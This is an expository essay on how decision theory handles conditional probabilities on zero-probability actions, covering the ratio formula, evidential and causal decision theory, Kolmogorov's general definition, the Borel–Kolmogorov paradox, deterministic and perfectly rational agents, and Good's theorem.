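# Conditioning on zero-probability events in decision theory

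## Conditional probability, expected utility and division by zero

The conditional probability of an event is its probability given that some other event occurs, such as the probability of rain given that the barometer has dropped. The standard formula divides by the probability of the assumed event, so it is undefined when that probability is zero. This is a technical matter in much of mathematics, but it causes more trouble in decision theory, the study of how an agent (a person, firm, program or anything else that makes choices) should act given what it believes and wants. Under one of the field's main theories, an agent uses conditional probabilities to work out how good the outcome is likely to be if it takes each action, and ranks the actions accordingly. But an agent that is already certain which action it will take gives every other action probability zero. The formula then yields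 no value for the alternatives, so the agent cannot compare them with the action it expects to take.

### Two bills on a table

Suppose an agent must take exactly one of two bills from a table, a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. A counterfeit bill is worth nothing, and the agent thinks that 5% of five-dollar bills and 10% of ten-dollar bills are counterfeit.

A *credence* is an agent's degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. A *partition* is a set of propositions of which exactly one is true. "The agent takes the five" and "the agent takes the ten" form a partition, and so do "the bill it takes is genuine" and "the bill it takes is counterfeit". Crossing them gives four combinations, and the agent has a credence in each:

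| | Genuine | Counterfeit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the five | 0.76 | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| Takes the ten | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

The right-hand column contains the agent's credences about its own choice. It leans towards the five, perhaps from habit.

Conditional probabilities come out of this table through the *ratio formula*:

P(X given A) = P(X and A) / P(A), provided that P(A) is above zero.

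Given that the agent takes the ten, the probability that the bill is genuine is 0.18 / 0.20, or 0.9. For the five it is 0.76 / 0.80, or 0.95.

The *evidential expected utility* of an action is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probability given that the agent takes the action. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome, and here it can simply be the dollars gained. If S ranges over a partition of states of the world, such as "genuine" and "counterfeit", then

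V(A) = sum over states S of P(S given A) × u(A and S).

The expected utility of taking the five is 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 0 = 4.75, and that of taking the ten is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. The agent should take the ten, even though it thought itself four times as likely to take the five. The probability it assigned to each action doesn't affect the result, because the ratio formula divides by that probability. If the ten's row contained 0.009 and 0.001, giving the agent only a 1% chance of taking the ten, the ratio would still be 0.9 and the expected utility 9.

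As Easwaran recounts in *Conditional Probabilities*, Leonard Savage's 1954 theory weights outcomes by the unconditional probability of each state, which suits problems where the states do not depend on what the agent does. In 1965 Richard Jeffrey proposed using probabilities conditional on the agent's act, for problems where the states may depend on it. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, gives a simple example. A student notices that, whether she passes her exam or fails it, she will have had more fun if she did not study, and concludes that she should not study. Her mistake is to ignore that studying makes passing more likely. Suppose the utilities are 1 for studying and passing, −8 for studying and failing, 5 for passing without studying and −2 for failing without studying. If her chance of passing is 90% when she studies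 and 20% when she does not, studying has an expected utility of 0.1 and not studying has an expected utility of −0.6.

According to evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the action with the highest evidential expected utility. According to causal decision theory (CDT), it should choose the action with the best expected effects, whatever else the action is evidence of.

The two theories agree about the bills, but they disagree when an action is evidence of something it does not cause, as in the puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb invented in 1960. A very good predictor has put £1,000,000 in a closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would also take a second box, which contains £1,000. If the agent is 95% confident that the prediction is correct, the evidential expected utility is 950,000 for taking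 one box and 51,000 for taking both, so EDT favors taking one. CDT favors taking both, because the closed box is already either full or empty and the second box adds £1,000 in either case.

### What disappears at zero

Now let the agent with the two bills become certain that it will take the five:

| | Genuine | Counterfeit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the five | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Takes the ten | 0 | 0 | 0 |

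The five is still worth 4.75. For the ten, the ratio formula calls for 0 / 0, which has no value.

To see why no value will do, it helps to write the formula as a multiplication, the product rule:

P(X and A) = P(X given A) × P(A).

The product rule, P(X and A) = P(X | A) × P(A), determines P(X | A) uniquely when P(A) is positive. When P(A) is zero, P(X and A) must also be zero, so the rule becomes 0 = x × 0, where x stands for P(X | A), and every number x satisfies it. Myrvold (2014) points out in *You Can't Always Get What You Want* that any probability function put in place of the missing conditional probabilities will satisfy the product rule, and that the usual response is to leave them undefined.

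This leaves the agent unable to use the new table to choose between the bills. If x is the probability that the bill is genuine given that the agent takes the ten, then the ten is worth 10x dollars, and the table is consistent with any value from 0 to 10 dollars. The ten is worth more than the five only if x is above 0.475, and the table doesn't determine whether it is. The post *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*, which discusses a choice between the same two bills without the counterfeits, calls the result of conditioning on the ten "complete garbage". It also notes that any positive probability of taking the ten, however small, restores the correct values.

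Treating an undefined conditional probability as zero is an easy mistake, and it changes the agent's choice. Setting P(genuine given ten) to zero means that the agent is sure the ten would be counterfeit. P(counterfeit given ten) must then be 1, because the conditional probabilities over a partition add up to 1. Setting both to zero violates that requirement and gives the ten an expected utility of 0. The agent then chooses the five, which has an expected utility of 4.75, only because undefined probabilities were entered as zeros.

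An undefined quantity also differs from an unknown one. Hájek (2003), in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, uses the example of two children who balance on a seesaw. An observer can tell that the ratio of their weights is 1 without knowing either weight, but only because each child has a weight. Unknown quantities exist, and further inquiry might reveal them. In the second table, the agent's credence that it takes the ten and its credence that it takes a genuine ten are both known to be exactly zero, so their ratio is undefined and further inquiry can't reveal one.

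### Probability zero and impossibility

An event of probability zero need not be impossible. Vovk (2026) reports in *The non-mathematical section of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* that Andrei Kolmogorov made this point in his 1933 book, which set out the standard axioms of probability. Kolmogorov observed that the axioms give the impossible event probability zero but that the converse does not follow. He also allowed that an event of probability zero, picked out in advance, might occur in a long enough series of trials. Vovk shows that this stronger claim is consistent with the first five of Kolmogorov's axioms but conflicts with the sixth, an axiom of continuity that most of modern probability theory relies on. The weaker observation holds with or without the sixth axiom.

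In Kolmogorov's mathematics, an event is a set of possible outcomes, and the impossible event is the empty set. According to November (2019), in *Zero Probability*, the main reason for calling other events of probability zero possible is that they contain outcomes. November adds that, on some interpretations of probability, an event can have probability zero on one assignment and positive probability on another. In the case of the bills, for example, an onlooker who has never met the agent may well give it a fair chance of taking the ten, while the agent itself assigns probability zero to doing so.

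A *null action* is an available action to which the agent gives credence zero. Taking the ten is a null action in the second table. It is still available, since the bill is within reach and there is a coherent story in which the agent picks it up.

A different difficulty arises when no possible outcome fits the condition. Pruss (2026) considers an agent that is perfectly rational and yet takes the option that no perfectly rational agent would take. Pruss calls conditioning on this "simply nonsense", in contrast with the merely technical problem of conditioning on a spinner's stopping at one exact point. The description of a null action therefore matters. "The agent takes the ten" describes a possible event, but adding "and is of a kind that never takes the ten" makes the description contradictory, and a theory of probability should not be expected to assign it a payoff.

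### Two sources of zeros

Probabilities of zero arise in two quite different ways.

One source of zero probabilities is a continuum of possibilities. Suppose an infinitely fine dart is thrown at the line from 0 to 1 and is equally likely to land anywhere. It must land on some point, yet each point has probability zero. Even if the throw were not uniform, some points would still have probability zero. At most two points can have a probability of 1/2 or more, at most three can have 1/3 or more, and so on, because the total cannot exceed 1. The points with positive probability therefore fit into a single list, and a continuum has too many points for any list. Conditioning on an exact point raises questions of its own, but we can't infer anything about the thrower's opinions from the zero itself, because any assignment of real-number probabilities must give some points zero.

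The other source of zero probabilities is certainty that something incompatible is the case. In Hájek's example, you are about to throw an ordinary die and give probability 1/2 each to its landing odd and its landing even. You then see that it has landed odd, and you revise your probability for even to zero. The example needs only these two possibilities, not a continuum.

The agent with the two bills is certain that it will take the five, so it gives taking the ten probability zero. Pruss (2026), in *A problem with perfectly rational agents and decision theory*, also derives a zero probability, but from the agent's own rationality. A perfectly rational agent that values leaving a coin fair at $3 and loading it at $2 is bound to leave it fair, so loading it has probability zero. Pruss (2026), in *Good's Theorem, perfect rationality, and conditioning on zero probability events*, suggests that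 even an ordinary person who must choose between a donut and a year of torture could reasonably put the chance of choosing the torture at zero.

An agent that can choose any exact quantity, such as how much water to pour, could also give each option probability zero because the options form a continuum. But most problems that decision theorists discuss have only a few actions, and an action has probability zero because the agent is certain it won't take it.

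### Is the formula at fault?

Many authors call the ratio formula the definition of conditional probability. If that is right, then "the probability that the bill is genuine, given that the agent takes the ten" has no meaning, and therefore no correct value, once the agent is certain that it will take the five.

Hájek disagrees. A writer may stipulate that a new symbol stands for a ratio, but people used the words "the probability of A, given B" long before the formula existed, and they rely on the ordinary sense of those words when they talk about learning from evidence or about choosing. The formula is therefore an *analysis*, an attempt to capture a notion we already had, and an analysis can fail. When the formula gives no value for some condition, the formula may be defective rather than the notion.

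Hájek's simplest test is the probability of a proposition given itself, which should surely be 1 unless the proposition is a contradiction. Yet once you have seen the die land odd, the ratio formula assigns no value to the probability that it landed even, given that it landed even. Defenders of the formula can reply that a rational agent never gives probability zero to a genuine possibility, so the case cannot arise. But then they must call the standard account of learning irrational, because on that account learning that the die landed odd raises that proposition to probability 1 and lowers its negation to 0. They must also call an omniscient being irrational, since it would be certain of everything that is true.

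Hájek keeps the ratio formula only as a constraint. When P(A) is positive and the probabilities are precise, the probability of X given A must equal the ratio P(X ∧ A)/P(A). When P(A) is zero, the formula imposes no constraint, and the conditional probability may have a value even though the ratio is undefined. This matters for decision theory because, as Hájek points out, Jeffrey's formula for the value of an action explicitly uses the ratio.

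It may be obvious that the agent takes the ten given that it takes the ten, but the agent cannot infer from this how likely the bill is to be counterfeit. To value the ten at $9, it needs a probability of 0.9 that the bill is genuine, which it bases on its opinion about ten-dollar bills in general. Hájek has examples closer to this. A fair coin unrelated to the dart should have probability 1/2 of landing heads, given that the dart hits some exact point. But intuition about such cases can mislead. Myrvold argues that several supposedly obvious answers for a continuum depend on symmetry assumptions that the original probabilities do not contain.

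Easwaran accepts much of Hájek's case when the zeros come from a continuum, but rejects it when they come from certainty. Once someone has completely ruled out that the die landed even, Easwaran sees no clear meaning in probabilities conditional on that outcome, and no use for them, since nobody will ever update on a hypothesis they have already eliminated. Easwaran compares these probabilities to if-then sentences. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy then someone else did" makes sense because we admit that we might be wrong about Oswald, whereas "if 7 isn't a prime number, then 8 is" is hard to interpret. Easwaran extends this view to choice, holding that the probabilities of outcomes given acts the agent did not perform are irrelevant to decision theory.

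That is plausible for past acts, but much less so for an agent that has yet to pick up either bill. In that case it also conflicts with Easwaran's own account of decision theory, which requires a probability for every state of the world conditional on every possible action, including taking the ten. If certainty about taking the five removes the ten from consideration, as seeing the die removes "even", then the missing value is harmless, but the agent is no longer choosing between two bills. If the agent is still choosing, it needs a value for the ten, and the ratio formula cannot provide one.

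## Kolmogorov's general definition and the choices it leaves open

The ratio formula also gives no value for many conditions that statisticians use every day. A doctor may want the probability of a stroke given that a patient's blood pressure has some exact value, but every exact value has probability zero. Kolmogorov's 1933 book contains a more general definition of conditional probability for such cases, and this definition is now standard in mathematics. It works for many conditions of probability zero, which raises the question of whether it also yields the missing value of the ten-dollar bill.

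### Defining all the values together

Take the two bills again, while the agent still gives taking the ten a probability of 0.2. The probability of a genuine bill is 0.95 given the five and 0.9 given the ten. Weighted by the probabilities of the two actions, these average to

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.94,

which is the unconditional probability of getting a genuine bill. Kolmogorov turned this fact about averages into a definition. To find the probability of an event X conditional on a partition:

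1. Give each member of the partition (each *cell*) a number, g. The number may differ between cells but not within one.
2. Take any set B made up of whole cells, and add up g over B, weighting each part of B by its probability.
3. Require the result to equal P(X and B), and do so for every such B.

In symbols, the requirement is

∫ over B of g dP = P(X and B),

where the integral is an ordinary weighted sum if there are only finitely many cells. Any function g that meets the requirement counts as a conditional probability of X given the partition, and its value on a cell is the probability of X given that cell. In his lecture notes *Conditional Expectation*, Kim (2025) describes g as the "best guess" about X for someone who learns only which cell is true.

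If a cell A has positive probability, taking B to be A alone gives g × P(A) = P(X and A), which is the ratio formula again. If the cells form a continuum, a single cell usually has probability zero and places no constraint on g. The constraints come from large collections of cells, such as all the blood pressures between 120 and 130. The sets B must form a *sigma-algebra*, which means that the complement of any set in the collection is also in it, and so is the union of any list of its sets. Gyenis, Hofer-Szabó and Rédei (2016) point out in *Conditioning using conditional expectations* that even elementary conditioning on one event A tacitly involves a sigma-algebra, consisting of A, its complement, the whole space and the empty set.

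The Radon–Nikodym theorem guarantees that at least one suitable function exists, but there may be more than one. Two functions that meet the requirement can disagree only on cells whose total probability is zero. Mathematicians call such functions *versions* of the same conditional probability.

### The Borel–Kolmogorov paradox

Suppose a random process picks a point on a sphere, with equal chances for equal areas. Given that the point lies on the great circle through Greenwich and both poles, how likely is it to be within 45 degrees of the equator? Half of the circle's length is that close to the equator, which suggests 1/2. But, as Myrvold notes, so is about 71% of the sphere's surface, and every point on the sphere lies on a great circle through both poles, which suggests about 0.71.

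Kolmogorov's definition can produce either answer. Let φ be the latitude, from −π/2 to π/2, and λ the longitude, from −π to π. Circles of latitude shrink towards the poles in proportion to cos φ, so the uniform distribution on the sphere has a density (a probability per unit of latitude and longitude) of cos φ / 4π. To condition on a longitude, divide this joint density by the density of the longitude itself, which is 1/2π:

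density of φ given λ = (cos φ / 4π) / (1/2π) = (cos φ) / 2.

The probability that the latitude lies between a and b is then (sin b − sin a) / 2. For latitudes within 45 degrees of the equator, it is 1/√2, or about 0.707. The Greenwich circle consists of two opposite meridians, and the same density applies to both, so the probability for the whole circle is also about 0.707.

Now condition on a latitude instead. The density of the latitude itself is (cos φ) / 2, so

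density of λ given φ = (cos φ / 4π) / ((cos φ) / 2) = 1/2π.

This density is uniform. Tilting the coordinates can make the Greenwich circle the new equator, and the density along it is then uniform too. The stretches within 45 degrees of the old equator still make up half of the Greenwich circle, so they now have probability 1/2. The circle contains the same points as before, and only the partition has changed, from circles that meet at two poles to circles that never meet.

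The difference comes from the shapes of the thin strips used to approximate each circle. The region between two neighboring meridians is widest at the equator and narrows to nothing at the poles, so most of its area is at low latitudes. A thin band around an equator has the same width all the way round. Makinson (2011), in *Conditional Probability in the Light of Qualitative Belief Change*, makes a similar argument about the chance that a point on the equator lies in the western hemisphere. Approximating the equator by ever thinner bands gives 1/2 only if each band has constant width, and gives a higher answer if the bands are thicker in the west.

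The same trouble arises without spheres. Myrvold imagines a number X drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1, and asks how likely it is to be 1/4, given that it is either 1/4 or 3/4. The two values seem equally likely. But we can also describe the draw by its square root, Y, which has density 2y. X is 1/4 when Y is 1/2, and X is 3/4 when Y is √3/2. The density of Y is 1 at 1/2 and about 1.73 at √3/2, so comparing densities of Y makes 3/4 the more likely value of X.

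### Should the partition matter?

Easwaran accepts that when the condition has probability zero, a conditional probability depends on the event, the condition and the partition the condition comes from. Hájek wants it to depend only on the event and the condition. Someone who asks how likely a point is to lie in the western hemisphere, given that it lies on the equator, seems to have asked a complete question without mentioning a partition.

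Easwaran quotes a practical form of this objection from the statisticians Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, who find the dependence unacceptable because a statistician may learn only that two quantities are equal and have to work out a distribution from that. Easwaran replies that the way the statistician learned this supplies the partition, and that ignoring it causes mistakes even in elementary problems. Suppose two of three prisoners, A, B and C, will be executed, and C asks a guard to name one of the other two who will die. On hearing a name, C reasons that two candidates for survival remain, so his own chance has risen from 1/3 to 1/2. But "A dies" and "B dies" don't form a partition, since both may be true. The guard's two possible answers do form one, and if the guard is equally likely to give either answer when C is going to survive, C's chance is still 1/3.

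Giving each great circle a single conditional distribution, whatever the partition, can also expose an agent to a certain loss. Suppose an agent holds that the distribution along any great circle is uniform. Before it learns the point's longitude, it gives a probability of 0.707 to the zone within 45 degrees of the equator. Once it learns the longitude, that probability drops to 0.5, whatever the longitude is. So it will pay 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the point is in the zone, and later sell the ticket back for 50 cents, losing 20 cents for certain. The agent has violated *conglomerability*, the principle that a probability must lie within the range of its values conditional on the cells of a partition. Easwaran keeps this principle by letting the distribution along a great circle depend on the partition. The main rival approach takes conditional probability as basic, in the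 form of Popper functions, and keeps a single distribution for each great circle but allows some failures of conglomerability.

Kolmogorov's definition also allows conditional probabilities that fail Hájek's test, the demand that any possible proposition have probability 1 given itself. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2001) study such cases in *Improper Regular Conditional Distributions*. In an example that Easwaran discusses, a number is drawn from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, each cell of the partition is a single number, and the sigma-algebra contains only the countable sets and their complements. Every set in the sigma-algebra has probability 0 or 1, so the averaging requirement holds if g is the unconditional probability of X. The probability that the number is 0.3, given that it is 0.3, is then zero. Easwaran blames the choice of sigma-algebra, which contains no intervals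 and so leaves out most of the information in the partition. If the sigma-algebra includes intervals, the absurd values disappear except perhaps on a set of cells with total probability zero.

Gyenis and colleagues call the Borel–Kolmogorov problem a "pseudo-paradox". They prove that no relabeling of the points turns one sigma-algebra into the other, so the two calculations for the great circle are not the same calculation in different coordinates. They also trace the preference for 1/2 to the symmetry of the sphere's geometry, which isn't part of its probability structure. Myrvold is willing to add that symmetry as an explicit assumption and shows that it works for circles and arcs, but it can't work for every condition. For example, the points on the equator whose longitude in degrees is a rational number form a countably infinite set, and symmetry would give each of them the same probability.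 Those probabilities must sum to 1, but they would sum to infinity if each were positive and to 0 if each were 0.

For decisions, Easwaran's side of this dispute is stronger. An agent's available actions already form a partition, so it is usually clear which partition to use. Dependence on the partition is still odd, since an action of probability zero could have different values on different menus even if the agent's credences are the same. But when the menu is finite, choosing the right partition does not help, because Kolmogorov's definition leaves open the probabilities conditional on an action of probability zero.

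### Why null actions remain unconstrained

Return to the agent that is certain it will take the five. The partition has two cells, "takes the five" and "takes the ten", and the sigma-algebra has four sets. Let g₅ and g₁₀ be the probabilities of a genuine bill given each action. The averaging requirement then amounts to four equations:

| Set B | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Neither action | 0 = 0 |
| Takes the five | g₅ × 1 = 0.95 |
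| Takes the ten | g₁₀ × 0 = 0 |
| Either action | g₅ × 1 + g₁₀ × 0 = 0.95 |

They fix g₅ at 0.95. In both places where g₁₀ appears, zero multiplies it, so any number will do.

The same thing happens with any finite number of actions. Let the actions be A₁ to Aₙ, and suppose that Aₖ has probability zero. Every set B in the sigma-algebra is a union of some of the actions, so the requirement for B is

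sum over the actions Aᵢ in B of gᵢ × P(Aᵢ) = P(X and B).

If B includes Aₖ, Aₖ contributes gₖ × 0 to the left side. It contributes P(X and Aₖ) to the right side, which is also zero because it can't exceed P(Aₖ). If B doesn't include Aₖ, gₖ doesn't appear in the equation. Changing gₖ therefore never makes a true equation false. If several actions have probability zero, each of their values can change independently. Kim states the same result for partitions with any countable number of cells, calling the value on a cell of probability zero "arbitrary".

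Easwaran's definition of a *regular* conditional probability also requires the values on every cell to obey the ordinary rules of probability. This excludes a probability of 7 and makes the probabilities of a genuine and a counterfeit bill add up to 1, but it still allows any split between the two. Two agents with the same unconditional credences can therefore satisfy Kolmogorov's definition and still prefer different bills.

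This freedom is usually harmless in mathematics, because different versions disagree only on cells with a total probability of zero. A statistician waiting for a measurement will almost certainly never observe one of those cells. But an agent choosing an action cannot ignore the disagreement, because it needs the value of a probability-zero action to decide whether to take it.

### Choosing a price

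Kolmogorov's definition is more useful to an agent that chooses from a continuum and hasn't made up its mind. Suppose a seller can charge any price from $0 to $10 for an item that costs it nothing. Its credence about its own price is uniform over that range, so each exact price has probability zero. It thinks the chance of a sale falls linearly from 1 at $0 to 0 at $10. It therefore gives a probability of 0.2 to charging between $4 and $6, and 0.1 to charging a price in that range and making a sale.

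The averaging requirement now has something to work with, because every interval of prices has positive probability. One function that meets it is

g(p) = 1 − p/10,

where g(p) is the probability of a sale given price p. The expected revenue at price p is p × (1 − p/10), which is highest at $5, where it equals $2.50.

Even here there are other versions. For example, g(9) could be 1 with every other value unchanged. The average over each interval stays the same, because a single price contributes nothing to it, but the seller now expects $9 from charging $9 and will do so. To exclude this version, the seller must also assume that g is continuous, meaning that tiny changes in price make only tiny changes in the chance of a sale. Only one version is continuous, because if two continuous functions differ at some price, one stays above the other throughout a small interval around that price. The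 interval has positive probability, so their averages over it would differ, and at least one function would violate the requirement. Easwaran uses a similar argument to pick out one version for the sphere.

Continuity is a reasonable assumption if the seller thinks buyers hardly notice a change of one cent. It may be wrong if buyers respond differently to exactly $5 than to nearby prices. The seller's unconditional credences could not reflect that difference, since they give "charges $5 and makes a sale" probability zero whether or not it exists. Easwaran sees no good reason to think that a continuous density is always available, and has no general rule for choosing a version when it isn't.

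The seller's uncertainty about its own price matters as much as the continuity. The usual formula for conditioning on a continuous variable divides by the variable's density, and Zitkovic (2013), in the lecture notes *Conditional Expectation*, states it only where that density is positive. Kim adds that where the density is zero, the function can take any value. Suppose the seller becomes certain that it will charge between $4 and $6. Continuity still makes the chance of a sale 0.4 at $6, but above $6 the function may take any continuous path from that value. It could rise to 1 at $10, making $10 look like the best price on the menu. If the seller becomes certain that it will charge exactly $5, its credences determine the chance of a sale only at $5. Every other price is then a null action, like taking the ten, even though the menu is still a continuum.

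## How a decision maker comes to give every action but one probability zero

The agent with the two bills is certain that it will take the five only because the example stipulates it. Several authors have given reasons why an agent, or someone assessing it, might actually become this certain. The agent may be a deterministic system, know that it is rational, or have already decided. The reason affects what the agent can still use to value the actions it won't take.

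### A complete description of a deterministic agent

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, looked for a procedure that takes a description of an environment and an agent inside it, and identifies the best action available to that agent. They worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and were thinking of AI systems that must decide well in untested situations. They wanted the procedure to define "the best available action" exactly, and no computer would have to run it.

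If an agent and its environment are both deterministic, their present state fixes everything that follows, so the agent will take exactly one action. Soares and Fallenstein take the list of available actions as given and ask how to evaluate each one. EDT does this by conditioning on each action. But a sufficiently accurate description of the agent and its environment gives probability zero to every action the agent will not take, so conditioning on any of those actions is undefined.

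In the example of the two bills, suppose an evaluator knows that the agent runs one of two programs. The first always takes the five and the second always takes the ten, and the evaluator gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Which program the agent runs is independent of which bills are counterfeit, so the evaluator still values the five at 4.75 and the ten at 9, as before, and concludes that taking the ten is best. It then reads the code and learns that the agent runs the first program. Its opinion about counterfeits hasn't changed, but it can no longer say which action is best, because taking the ten now has probability zero and therefore no evidential expected utility.

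Soares and Fallenstein consider adding some uncertainty about what the agent will do, but find this unsatisfactory. In the example, it would mean giving the second program some probability again after the code has ruled it out. Real randomness in the environment, such as a cosmic ray that might disturb the agent's circuits, would keep the probability above zero but would create another problem.

### Whose probabilities?

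A deterministic agent may not know what it will do until it finishes computing its decision. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single program can work out, for every program, whether that program will ever stop running, let alone what it will output. It may therefore be impossible for any computer to work out which actions have probability zero.

Soares and Fallenstein concede that nobody could run their idealized procedure. This does not damage their argument, because a definition can be clear even if nobody can compute the thing it defines. For example, the shortest program that prints a given text is well defined, although no general method can find it.

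The objection has more force if the probabilities belong to the agent. EDT tells an agent to use its own credences, and a deterministic agent that doesn't know its own program can give the five 0.8 and the ten 0.2, like anyone else. The ratio formula then works as usual. To get the zeros into the agent's own credences, more is needed than determinism. Let C be the agent's program and i its complete input, and suppose that C outputs "five" when given i. The agent will give the ten probability zero if it is certain

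1. that it is running C on i,
2. that C outputs "five" when given i, and
3. that it will carry out whatever C outputs.

The second is a mathematical truth, and standard treatments of probability give every such truth probability 1. An agent that meets this standard and knows its own code and input therefore also knows its output. An agent halfway through its computation doesn't meet the standard, so it can be uncertain about its action. But Turing's theorem doesn't guarantee this uncertainty. It rules out only a method that works for every program, and some programs are easy to predict, such as one that ignores its input and takes the five.

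People don't know themselves this well, so determinism alone doesn't prevent them from using EDT. The problem arises for someone who wants to define the best action from a complete description. That evaluator could use the agent's credences, but would then inherit the agent's mistakes. If the agent wrongly thinks that 60% of ten-dollar bills are counterfeit, it values the ten at only $4, and the evaluator would have to agree that taking the five is best. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a standard that would count this choice as an error.

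### An agent that knows it is rational

Pruss also concludes that the rejected action has probability zero, but without referring to programs. Suppose an agent compares two actions, A and B, and finds that A has the higher evidential expected utility. If the agent is perfectly rational, it has no chance of doing B, so B has probability zero and its expected utility is undefined. But A was the rational choice because its expected utility was higher than B's.

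Pruss's argument is about the agent's chance of doing B, whereas EDT uses the agent's credences. For its credence in doing B to be zero too, the agent must know that it is perfectly rational and that A is the better option. If comparing the options takes an hour, the agent can be unsure what it will do for most of that time, but there is no such period of doubt if the answer is obvious from the start.

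One reply is that nobody is perfectly rational, so there is always some chance of choosing the worse action. Pruss's case of a choice between a donut and a year of torture tests this reply. If a person gives choosing the torture probability zero, its expected utility is undefined, and evidential decision theory cannot explain why taking the donut is rational, even though the choice is very easy.

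Pruss is unsure whether this objection succeeds. The person might mishear the question or press the wrong button, and even a one-in-a-trillion chance of such a mistake is enough for the ratio formula to apply. But it would be strange if the case for the donut depended on that chance. Someone who eliminated every possible mistake would have just as good a reason to avoid the torture, but could no longer state it in EDT's terms.

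### Good's theorem on free information

Pruss has a second reason for wanting to make sense of a perfectly rational agent. The statistician I. J. Good published a short proof in 1967 that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, credits the result to both Savage and Good. It applies to a decision maker who updates by conditioning on what she learns. Information is free here if getting it costs nothing and doesn't affect anything that the success of the available actions depends on.

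Suppose a walker thinks the probability of rain is 0.4. Her utilities are:

| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the umbrella | 7 | 5 |
| Leaves the umbrella | 0 | 10 |

Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.4 × 7 + 0.6 × 5 = 5.8, and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 = 6, so with no other information she leaves it.

Now she can look at a free forecast, which is right 80% of the time in either kind of weather. The probability of a forecast of rain is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44. Her expected utilities after each forecast are:

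| | After a forecast of rain | After a forecast of dry weather |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of rain | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| Takes the umbrella | 6.45 | 5.29 |
| Leaves the umbrella | 2.73 | 8.57 |

She should take the umbrella after a forecast of rain and leave it otherwise. Before she sees the forecast, this plan is worth 0.44 × 6.45 + 0.56 × 8.57, or about 7.64. The forecast is therefore worth 1.64 to her.

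The general proof rests on the fact that she could always ignore what she learns. For each possible result e, the best action given e is at least as good, given e, as the action she would have taken without looking. Averaging over the results gives

sum over e of P(e) × (highest EU given e) ≥ highest EU without the information,

where EU is expected utility. The two sides are equal if no result would give her a reason to change her action.

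The left-hand side assumes that she will take the best action whatever she learns. Suppose instead that she always leaves the umbrella when she has no forecast, but forecasts confuse her, and after seeing one she does the wrong thing 60% of the time. Always doing the wrong thing after a forecast would be worth 4.16, so looking at the forecast is worth only 0.4 × 7.64 + 0.6 × 4.16, or about 5.55, and she would do better not to look. As Pruss points out, the usual lesson of the theorem, that more information leads rational agents to better decisions, is false of imperfect agents. The lesson is about what a perfectly rational agent would choose, so we can't keep it if we reject that agent as unrealistic.

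A perfectly rational walker who knows what she will do has these credences before she looks:

| | Forecast of rain | Forecast of dry weather |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the umbrella | 0.44 | 0 |
| Leaves the umbrella | 0 | 0.56 |

Each action has positive probability at this stage, but each has probability zero given one of the forecasts. To show that taking the umbrella is best after a forecast of rain, she needs the value of leaving it after that forecast. Its evidential expected utility depends on the probability of rain given that the forecast is for rain and she leaves the umbrella, a combination she is certain won't occur.

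Good's theorem still holds. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz notes that Good's proof assumes Savage's version of decision theory, which doesn't condition on the action. The umbrella figures come from the same method, so 2.73 is calculated using the probability of rain given the forecast alone. Pruss also accepts the theorem as mathematics. The difficulty is in applying it to an agent that evaluates its actions by conditioning on them.

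A defender of EDT might say that umbrellas don't affect the weather, so the probability of rain should be the same whether or not the walker leaves hers behind. Probability theory expresses this kind of independence as

P(S and A) = P(S) × P(A).

If A has positive probability, dividing both sides by P(A) gives P(S given A) = P(S), as the defender wants. If A has probability zero, both sides are zero and the equation holds for every state, including states that A would affect. For example, the student's chance of passing is 90% if she studies and 20% if she doesn't, but once she is certain that she won't study, studying and passing satisfy the equation. The walker may well be right that her umbrella makes no difference to the rain, but she can't express this with the ratio formula or the equation for independence.

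Pruss thinks the theorem can probably be extended to imperfect agents that get closer and closer to perfection. In the example, if the walker takes the wrong action with probability ε whether or not she has seen a forecast, the forecast is worth 1.64 − 3.28ε to her, which approaches 1.64 as ε shrinks. Pruss would prefer an account that doesn't need imperfect agents.

### A decision already made

An agent can also give its other options probability zero just by making up its mind. For example, the earlier agent that leaned towards the five, with credences of 0.8 and 0.2, works out that the ten is better, decides to take it, and becomes certain that it will.

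In Jeffrey's theory every proposition with positive probability has a value, which measures how welcome the news of its truth would be. That includes the trivial proposition "A or not-A", which tells the agent nothing and so has the value of the status quo:

V(A or not-A) = P(A) × V(A) + P(not-A) × V(not-A).

Before the decision, the status quo is worth 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 4.75 = 5.6, so taking the ten, which is worth 9, is better by 3.4. After the decision, taking the ten has probability 1 and the status quo is worth 9, the same as taking the ten. Taking the five no longer has a value. Joyce, in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, reports that several critics found this absurd. He states their complaint using a phrase from Jeffrey's *A note on the kinematics of preference* (1977), that the agent's awareness of its preference for its best option "reduces preference to indifference".

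Joyce counts Spohn among these critics, citing *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model* (1977). Spohn argues more broadly that a model of decision should not contain probabilities for the agent's available actions, whether or not the agent has made up its mind. His reason is that the agent chooses the action it likes best, however probable that action is, so none of its choices, preferences or bets could reveal such a probability.

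Spohn also shows that these probabilities can enter a model unnoticed. If the student has an unconditional probability of passing, then it fixes her probability of studying:

P(study) = (P(pass) − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2).

Suppose a student thinks she has a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she doesn't. If she puts her overall chance of passing at 55%, she must give studying a probability of 0.5. If she puts it at 90%, she must be certain that she will study, even if she has never considered the question. Spohn concludes that a model must leave out unconditional probabilities for any event that depends on what the agent does, as well as probabilities for the actions themselves.

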